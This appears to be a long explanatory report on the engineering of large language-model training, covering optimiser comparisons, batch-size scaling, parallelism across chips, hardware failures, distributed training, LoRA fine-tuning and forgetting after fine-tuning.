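Muon's main advantage may be that it tolerates larger batches. Beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to each update does little to reduce the number of steps. In these experiments, AdamW became unstable or less efficient as batches grew, while Muon kept training well with 50 million or more tokens per batch. Larger batches let developers use more chips at once and finish sooner. However, the comparison at 72 billion isn't fully controlled, because only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually at the start.

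### Fewer tokens, but not always less time

An optimiser can need fewer tokens and still take longer to train a model. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests on small language and image models when both were given equal data. AdamW did better on language when both were given equal training time, because the version of Muon tested spent over half of that time on its own calculations.

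Larger models have this problem too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generation models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss per step at every size, but its steps took longer, so AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. More efficient code can remove most of this slowdown when batches are large. ARO, which also adds matrix calculations, processed tokens only 3% more slowly than AdamW at 8 billion parameters.

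A lower pre-training loss also doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pre-trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters, then measured how well they learned new material and how much they forgot. Muon always gave the lower pre-training loss, but with enough pre-training data, AdamW's models had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. On a set of mathematics questions, the advantage switched to AdamW at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest.

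They suggest Muon's predictions become easier to disturb. In models trained on a lot of data, the gap between the correct token's logit and the wrong ones was smaller relative to the spread of the wrong ones. If the crossover stayed as low in larger models, AdamW would be the better starting point for nearly all current language models. But 600 million parameters is small, and fine-tuning on one narrow data set is much simpler than the post-training companies use.

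### What adoption shows

Developers already train very large models with Muon, although this dispute is unresolved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models pre-trained with it. The first two have a trillion parameters or more. AdamW remains the reference optimiser for most language-model training, according to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), and the K2 Team used AdamW for its 375-billion-parameter model.

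These runs show that Muon can train very large models successfully, at least with safeguards such as Kimi K2's limit on attention scores, and that several companies expected it to be worth adopting. They don't show how much computation Muon saved, because no developer has published a matching AdamW run at that size. Comparing the models with their predecessors wouldn't isolate the optimiser's effect, because their data and architecture also differ. A successful run is consistent with a 1.4-fold speed-up, which would save 29% of the training computation, or a 1.1-fold speed-up, which would save only 9%.

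A speed-up measured at one size is therefore useful evidence about larger models only when combined with a trend across sizes, with both optimisers tuned and every training run completed at each size. Developers could measure such a trend without repeating a trillion-parameter run. Training dense models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, once with each optimiser, would take about 8% of the arithmetic used to pre-train Kimi K2. Trying three learning rates for each combination of model size and optimiser would raise that to about a quarter.

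## How is one training run spread over tens of thousands of chips?

Even with the best optimiser, a single chip is far too slow to train a large model. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would need about 67 years to pre-train the K2 Team's largest model. It also couldn't hold the model during training. With AdamW, each parameter typically takes 16 bytes: four for the master copy of the weight, eight for the two running averages, two for the 16-bit working copy and two for the gradient. The model's 375 billion parameters would therefore need 6,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 43 of the team's chips, not counting the intermediate values that backpropagation needs.

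Engineers therefore divide both the model and the work among the chips. The chips then have to exchange results, and a chip usually isn't computing while it waits for a message.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What it splits | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | Each weight matrix | Partial sums | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
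| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Each token's list of numbers | At every boundary between groups of layers |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture of experts | Each token's list of numbers | On the way to the experts and back, in every layer that has them |

In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model each process a share of the batch. All copies must make the same update, so they add their gradients and share the total, an operation called all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) that each copy has to receive almost two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are. The copies can also divide up the optimiser's records, so that each updates only its own portion of the weights and sends the new values to the others.

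Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across chips, which helps when the layer is too big or too slow for one chip. Suppose two chips each take half of a token's list of numbers and the matching half of a weight matrix. Each chip computes a partial sum for every output, and the chips must add their partial sums together to get the right answer. They have to do this many times per update, so according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, developers use tensor parallelism only over very fast connections, such as those between chips in one server.

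Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips hold successive parts of the model and the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one group works at a time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, which follow one another through the layers. With p groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

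With eight groups, chips are idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 11% with 56. But a chip has to read its weights from memory again for every microbatch, so very small microbatches are inefficient. A newer schedule can remove all the idle time. In the backward pass, other groups need only the derivatives that a layer passes down, so chips can delay calculating the gradients for their own weights until they would otherwise be idle. This schedule needs at least 15 microbatches for eight groups, and about twice as much memory as an ordinary interleaved schedule.

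Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, an earlier language model, was trained with 64 copies of the model. Each copy had eight pipeline stages, and eight chips shared the matrices in each stage, so the run used 4,096 GPUs (the type of chip most developers use). Combining methods is efficient because the numbers of copies, stages and chips per stage multiply, while the communication each method requires only adds up. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplest calculation, the way to use 16 times as many chips with the least communication is to double the number of copies and stages and quadruple the number of chips that share each matrix.

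### How many copies are worth having?

Extra copies of the model are attractive because they communicate only once per update, but each needs some text to work on. The K2 Team's batches of 34 million tokens contained about 4,000 texts, so the team could have used at most about 4,000 copies without enlarging the batches or splitting individual texts between chips.

Batches beyond the critical batch size bring little further benefit, because the gradient is already accurate enough. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the formula

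progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + b₀/b)

where b is the batch size and b₀ depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ. When b equals b₀, an update makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91% of it, so ten times the computation buys only 1.8 times the progress.

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the critical batch size for models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They counted the updates each model needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. Ideally, doubling the batch halves the number of updates. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a model needs 20% more updates than this ideal.

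According to the fitted law, making a model ten times as large made its critical batch size about three times as large when the amount of training text grew too, but only 1.2 times as large when the amount of text stayed fixed. In a 302-million-parameter model, increasing the text alone raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both. So longer training, rather than a bigger model, seems to make larger batches useful.

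Their law for the amount of text, as Epoch AI converts it to tokens, is

critical batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

For the 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage of the K2 Team's largest run, this gives 28 million tokens per batch, fairly close to the 34 million the team used. The match may be partly luck, because the team trained on around 600 times as much text as the law is based on.

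In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a single run. They continued training from checkpoints of two models, OLMo 1B and 7B, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch that hadn't raised the loss by more than 0.01. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each). The pattern was similar for both models, which supports the finding that model size matters little. The usual shortcut, estimating the critical size from the noise in the gradients, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

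This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later, which Merrill and colleagues call batch-size warm-up. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 texts per batch and doubling the batch size after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. At each doubling, they multiplied the learning rate by √2. After a further 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a run that used the small batch throughout, and training took 43% fewer updates than that run. A run that used the largest batch from the start took 75% fewer updates but finished with a loss of 2.551. The small-batch run did slightly better on question-answering tasks, so warm-up appears to reduce the number of updates without doing much harm.

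It's less clear how far batches can keep growing. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size for a whole run grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, but Merrill and colleagues' curves for OLMo flatten during training. Both findings can hold for a while, because the early period of small batches matters less in a longer run. But if the plateau is real, the growth should eventually stop. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curves would produce the square-root law.

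### When a chip fails

In ordinary synchronous training, every chip has to work at the same time, so one failure stops the whole run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. With eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers.

Meta has since improved on this. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The most common source was the GPUs' main memory, at 23%. Faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7% after Meta began removing malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

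If servers hold eight GPUs each, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. A job that size would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or every 50 minutes, at the newer rate, and every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of every 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. With eight GPUs per server, that would mean each server failed almost three times as often as in the smaller job. The discrepancy matters because the benefit of their method depends heavily on the failure rate.

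After a failure, all the chips normally reload the last checkpoint, which holds the optimiser's records and the position in the training text as well as the weights. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, cite a formula for the best interval:

interval = s + √(s² + 2s(f + r))

where s is the time to save, f the time between failures and r the time to restart. Suppose that saving takes half a minute, restarting takes 10 minutes and failures come every 50 minutes. The best interval is then about 8 minutes, and the formula for useful time that goes with it gives only 73%.

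Programs can save faster by writing to disk in the background or by keeping the checkpoint in another machine's memory. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared such methods on eight GPUs. In one common arrangement, saving to disk slowed training least, by 0.5%, while a copy kept in memory could be restored in about 17 milliseconds. A third method saves only when a failure is about to happen, instead of at regular intervals, so it can't help with a crash that comes without warning.

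At 100,000 GPUs, however, most of the delay comes from restarting. In Meta's tests, connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Even with spare GPUs ready, which saved up to five minutes of waiting for replacements, a restart took about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves about 8 minutes for training, or about 44% of the time.

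Meta's solution is to let the healthy copies continue. In its full-scale test, 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters ran on 8,192 GPUs each. Recovery works as follows:

1. When a GPU fails, its whole copy goes offline and the other 11 continue with smaller batches.
2. The failed copy restarts with replacement hardware. While the others work on the next step, it fetches the latest weights and optimiser records directly from them.
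3. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. All-reduce gives it the same total as the others, so it makes the same update and is back in step with them.

A copy of the model that missed a calculation can contribute a zero gradient instead of redoing it, because the copy needs only the total gradient to make the right update.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time when everything stops from 10 minutes to 3. Training runs at 11/12 of full speed for the other 7 minutes, so useful time rises to (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. In the only full-scale experiment, however, dealing with the failure took about three minutes and rejoining took another 100 seconds, which would make useful time about 72%. The 3-minute estimate assumes that two later fixes each save 45 seconds, but the team hadn't yet been able to rerun the test. If failures came every 50 minutes instead,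 useful time would be 80% with full restarts and could reach 93% with the new scheme.

Removing copies also changes the batch size, which could harm the model. The team tested this by training models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 256 GPUs, and repeatedly shutting down up to three copies at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated but ended about where it did in runs without failures. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy copies made the fluctuations smaller. These results are encouraging, but the method has had only one short trial at full size.

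Lee and colleagues expect a failure every five minutes on 600,000 GPUs, and they expect that restarting could take over an hour. They propose having each copy also train on some of the other copies' text, so that another copy can take over if one fails. In simulations, training finished 40 to 50% sooner than with ordinary duplication, but it used two to three times the normal computation. For now, letting a failed copy drop out seems to take much less computation.

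### Wrong answers without an error message

Silent data corruption is harder to handle than a crash because the hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large runs to hidden defects that affect results only under certain conditions or after enough wear. All-reduce mixes any resulting wrong gradient into every copy's update. Later checkpoints save any damage that remains, so rolling back helps only if engineers know when the damage began.

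The damage may appear later as a loss spike, or it may make the finished model worse without any visible sign. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that the largest initial error isn't always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others keep biasing later updates. It also cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such corruption could affect a run of that size every one to two weeks.

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical failures and silent corruption caused only 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total. These came from seven machines, but each took several hours to several days to investigate. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. To find faulty machines, Meta's engineers run the same training steps on many servers, with all sources of randomness removed, and look for any whose result differs.

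*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a program that tries to catch the error during training by repeating the latest step when it detects a suspicious update. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The program can't correct errors that look like ordinary noise, though many of these may be harmless.

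### How far can the work be divided?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month training run could be before moving data became the main obstacle. In their main results, chips spend much more time idle once a run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible in three months. Epoch AI's summary puts these limits at 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training computation keeps growing about fivefold a year from that level, runs would reach the first limit in 2027.

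The first limit is how finely matrices can be divided before chips spend too much time waiting for data. An H100, the NVIDIA chip in the main calculation, can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. To stay busy, it must use each number it reads in many calculations, which requires matrices with roughly 900 or more rows and columns. With 20 tokens per parameter, training computation grows as the square of model size, but the arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows much more slowly. Training a larger model in three months therefore requires splitting each layer across more chips, which gives each chip a smaller piece.

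The second limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes however little it contains. Epoch AI gives a simple derivation:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, it needs 20N/B updates.
2. Each update passes through L layers forward and backward, with about two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If the chips exchange partial sums after each, that makes 4L exchanges in sequence.
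3. If each exchange takes at least t seconds, an update takes at least 4Lt seconds, however many chips there are.

The largest possible model therefore has

N = run length × B / (80 × L × t)

With 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds per exchange, N is about 400 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, in roughly 2 billion updates of 4 milliseconds each.

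The full model assumes that the batch grows as the cube root of model size and that routers divide tokens evenly among the experts. It leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens and some smaller operations. Most of these simplifications are optimistic, so real runs could hit the limits earlier. Current training practice also lowers the latency limit. At 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20, with the same batch size and depth, it falls 20-fold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

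Larger batches would raise both limits because they reduce the number of updates and leave more work to divide within each one. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' law, idle time didn't start to grow until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But at that size the law gives batches of roughly 340 million tokens, 20 times the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured, so I wouldn't rely on that estimate. Optimisers such as Muon that work well with larger batches may help too. The other option is to make models wider and shallower, since chips can divide a layer's width but have to process layers in order. Nobody has established how much worse such models would be for the same amount of computation.

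Better hardware doesn't always raise the limits. Epoch AI found that the H100 had a lower efficient limit than its predecessor, the A100, because calculation had sped up more than memory and connections. Latency had improved most slowly since 2017. Faster connections that already existed in 2024 could raise the first limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect hardware improvements to allow at most a hundredfold increase in the size of training runs. No one appears to have published the same calculation for chips newer than the H100, so it isn't known whether they have changed the limits.

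Hardware faults could also become a serious problem at this scale, although Epoch AI doesn't consider them a fundamental limit. At the speed Meta reached per H100, finishing a 10²⁸ FLOP run in three months would take almost 3 million H100s. With eight per server and 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, the run would be interrupted about every two minutes. Faster chips would reduce the number needed, but a run that stops completely for each failure would still be unworkable.

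### Why not train for longer?

A longer run needs fewer chips for the same computation, and it relaxes the latency limit. In the formula, extending a run from three months to nine triples the size of the largest possible model, and so allows nine times the computation. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

But a run that starts early is stuck with older methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these make a given budget about four times as effective for every year a developer waits. If the model has to be ready by a fixed date, the useful computation from a run of t years is proportional to

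t × 4.05^(−t)

This is highest at t = 0.715, or 8.6 months. Starting earlier would add training time, but missing later improvements would outweigh that gain. Uncertainty about the rates of progress gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If the trend at the time of the analysis continued, run lengths would reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018, so developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in computation. The limit is economic, and developers could exceed it if progress slowed or if they found ways to adopt new methods partway through a run.

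### Copies at distant sites

Developers can also get more chips by using several sites, but the connections between distant sites are slow. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything. The sites then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange. An outer optimiser uses this average as a gradient to update the shared weights, and every site continues training from the updated weights.

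DiLoCo adds new settings, such as the outer learning rate. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to predict them, then tested the predictions on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. As predicted, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism, with less than a hundredth of the communication. But *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies had compared only losses, and that researchers knew little about how well models trained with DiLoCo performed after fine-tuning.

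The original method still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. It divides the model's weights into 24 parts and exchanges one part per step, which spreads out the network traffic. A central program merges the copies that have reported and waits only briefly for late ones. It gives more influence to copies that have processed more text.

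In a test with eight copies on two generations of chips, the chips were busy 84% of the time when the system waited for every copy. Without any wait, they were always busy, but the model's average score on text tasks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A brief wait kept them busy and gave a score of 55.3.

The Google team then simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight loosely synchronised copies, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that can drop failed chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored about the same with either method.

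This failure rate is almost ten times the one Meta reported, assuming eight GPUs per server. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 130,000 chips in the simulation. The advantage was smaller in the nearest case the team modelled, which had 150,000 chips, at 98% compared with 88%.

Loose synchronisation also makes it easier to borrow spare chips. In another test, the team doubled the number of chips for part of a run while keeping total computation the same. Training took 25% less time with the decoupled method but 2% more with ordinary data parallelism, which lost time adding chips and exchanging gradients over slow connections.

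Loose synchronisation doesn't remove the latency limit, because each copy still has to process its layers and updates in order. No public test of it has come near the size of the largest runs either. The team simulated over a million chips but used only thousands. Its 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, around 1/300 of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its largest model.

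## What does it take to adapt a very large model after training?

Fine-tuning every weight of a finished model with AdamW typically takes the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter as pre-training, however little new data there is. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes, enough to fill 114 chips like the K2 Team's, before counting any intermediate values. Each adapted version takes another two terabytes of storage at 16 bits per weight.

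By the same rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 25.6 terabytes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how engineers trained all the model's weights further on a cluster of Ascend chips. With the open-source recipe they started from, communication took 52.2% of the chips' program running time, and the chips did useful arithmetic at only 11.67% of their maximum speed. The engineers raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently and rewriting slow operations. The training improved the model's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and resource allocation, from 70.16% to 77.33%. The fine-tuning stage used only about 10,000 examples.

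### Training a small correction

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. For a weight matrix W with n rows and n columns, the formula is

adapted W = W + α × B × A

where A has r rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and α is a fixed multiplier. The number r is the rank. A squeezes the layer's n inputs into r numbers, and B expands them back to n. One of the two matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the correction is zero at first.

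An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 131,072 weights each, so LoRA trains 262,144 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. Full fine-tuning needs about 1,074 megabytes for this matrix, nearly eight times the 138 megabytes that LoRA needs. Almost all of LoRA's memory, 134 megabytes, holds the frozen weights, which have no gradients or optimiser records, and the adapter takes the other 4.

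*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites the original LoRA results for GPT-3. LoRA cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is two bytes for each of the model's 175 billion weights. It trained 37.7 million weights, about 0.02% of the total, and matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on two language tests. Engineers can save more memory by storing the frozen weights in fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, they have fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte chip.

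LoRA saves more memory than arithmetic. Training still runs the whole network forward and passes derivatives back through every frozen layer, which takes four of the usual six FLOP per weight per token. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Full fine-tuning used more than twice as much memory as LoRA at rank 256, but each step took about the same time.

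After training, engineers can add B × A to the original weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep the adapters separate, so many versions can share one frozen model. At 16 bits per weight, the GPT-3 adapter takes up 75 megabytes, while another full copy would take up 350 gigabytes.

### How few parameters does a task need?

LoRA works because, as Aghajanyan and colleagues found, fine-tuning often needs only a few directions of change. To measure how few, they restricted training to

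new weights = old weights + P × z

where z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, typically 90%. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, 200 numbers were enough on a test of recognising paraphrases. Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Presumably pre-training has already built most of what the task requires, and fine-tuning only has to change how the model uses it.

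Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It first finds the main directions in which each frozen matrix stretches its inputs. It then changes the matrix by

U × S × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) × Vᵀ

where U, S and V hold those directions and the amounts of stretching, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share the same ones.

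In one paper, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 15-point gain depends on how one tests the original model, though. Elsewhere the paper gives a starting score of 88.2%, taken from another study, and a score of 91.8% after training 13 numbers.

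Their results on a wider set of tests are more informative. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and five other mathematics tests:

| Model | No training | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

With about 200 numbers, the larger model achieved 87% of the gain from training all its weights. It achieved 66% with 13 numbers, while the smaller model achieved only 29% with 16. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models need smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance. The shares are approximate because the first and last columns come from another study.

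The model probably didn't learn much mathematics when only 13 parameters were trained. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, less than a short sentence of text. More likely, the training made the model use abilities it already had. Qwen's pre-training data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more trained parameters to reach the same performance.

The training method also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on written solutions, training 13 parameters gave 83% on GSM8K, and training 120 gave only 84%. They suggest that the model has to learn every word of the solutions, including irrelevant details, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. Fine-tuning on solutions worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

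This helps explain why LoRA sometimes matches full fine-tuning and sometimes falls short. According to Morris and colleagues, John Schulman and others found in 2025 that LoRA could match full fine-tuning even at rank 1. But Dan Biderman and others reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA at ordinary low ranks did substantially worse on programming and mathematics, where they trained on up to 20 billion tokens. A small adapter seems to be enough to change how a model behaves, but not to teach it a large body of new material.

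### Scaling LoRA's learning rate

A learning rate that works at one rank may not work at another. Chen and colleagues derived correction rules using the same kind of argument as µP. Suppose A starts random, B starts at zero and α is 1. If every weight in A moves by the learning rate η, each of the r numbers that A produces can change by η × n, because the n terms can all add in the same direction. B multiplies these changes by about η and adds up r of them, so the layer's output changes by about η² × n × r. To keep this change the same size as n or r grows, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/√(n × r).

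If B starts random and A starts at zero, B's typical weight is 1/√r, where r is the rank. The r changes then add up with mostly random signs, so their sum grows as √r, which cancels the 1/√r. The output therefore changes by about η × n, where η is the learning rate and n is the width, so η has to fall as 1/n to keep that change from growing with width.

| Matrix that starts random | α | Best learning rate at fixed width | Going from rank 16 to rank 256 |
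|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Falls as 1/√r | Divide by 4 |
| A | 1/r | Constant | No change |
| B | 1 | Constant | No change |

The arrangement in the last row also has the same width rule as full fine-tuning. In experiments, the best learning rates for the two methods were usually close, though the shared rule doesn't guarantee that they match. Engineers could therefore search for a learning rate with LoRA on cheaper chips, then use it to train all the weights. The experiments covered language, image and mixed models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested learning rates a factor of two apart, so they couldn't detect small differences between the best rates.

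### Forgetting

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit new data, and the new loss includes no penalty for losing old abilities. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. All four got worse on six tests of general ability. Among runs that reached the same training loss on the conversations, those with higher learning rates forgot more, so forgetting doesn't depend only on how well a model fits the new data.

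Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simple approximation:

rise in the old loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on how far its weights move and how sharply the pre-training loss curves upward in that direction. The slope of that loss hardly matters, because pre-training has already made it small. Moving the weights twice as far causes four times as much forgetting, and the same move causes more forgetting where the loss curves more sharply.

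### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They chose the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

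Longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune, possibly because its weights become more sensitive to change. Researchers tested this by pre-training small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, pre-training improved a model faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy version improved too. Beyond some point, the added damage outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, and larger changes to the weights made the turning point come earlier.

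Rofin and colleagues confirmed that later checkpoints forget more, but they attribute this mainly to the falling learning rate. In the simplest case, gradient descent with learning rate η moves towards the bottom of a parabola with curvature c, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved places, and lowering it lets the model settle there. It isn't certain that this applies to language models trained with AdamW. But in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Forgetting in the 3-billion-parameter model jumped at the same time.

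The learning rate probably isn't the whole cause. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those with more training were still more sensitive.

Other experiments support the link with sharpness. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without lowering the learning rate at the end. The models' pre-training losses were 0.071 and 0.127 higher than with the best ordinary schedule, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models trained with ordinary schedules. The 0.3-point gain is so small that it could be noise, but the 1.1-point gain is more convincing.

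Watts and colleagues reduced sharpness directly. Their method moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step, so they used it only for the final 50 billion tokens of training, on a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. Three of the researchers also worked on the original overtraining study, so the other two groups provide more independent support.

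It's much less clear whether overtraining harms larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see this harm in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the harm appeared in OLMo-1B. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so by this measure small models trained for very long are more at risk than the biggest ones. The K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 6,000 tokens per parameter, and its published checkpoints would allow a useful test.

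### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity means that a network gets worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this at the AI company Zyphra. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters as follows:

1. Train on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian.
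2. Make a copy of the model, train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and measure how quickly its loss falls.
3. Discard the copy and repeat the cycle with fresh text.

Learning other languages initially helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted the point of decline with

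number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × parameters^0.83

so doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts trouble after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both predictions are consistent with the OLMo results, although those came from a different kind of training.

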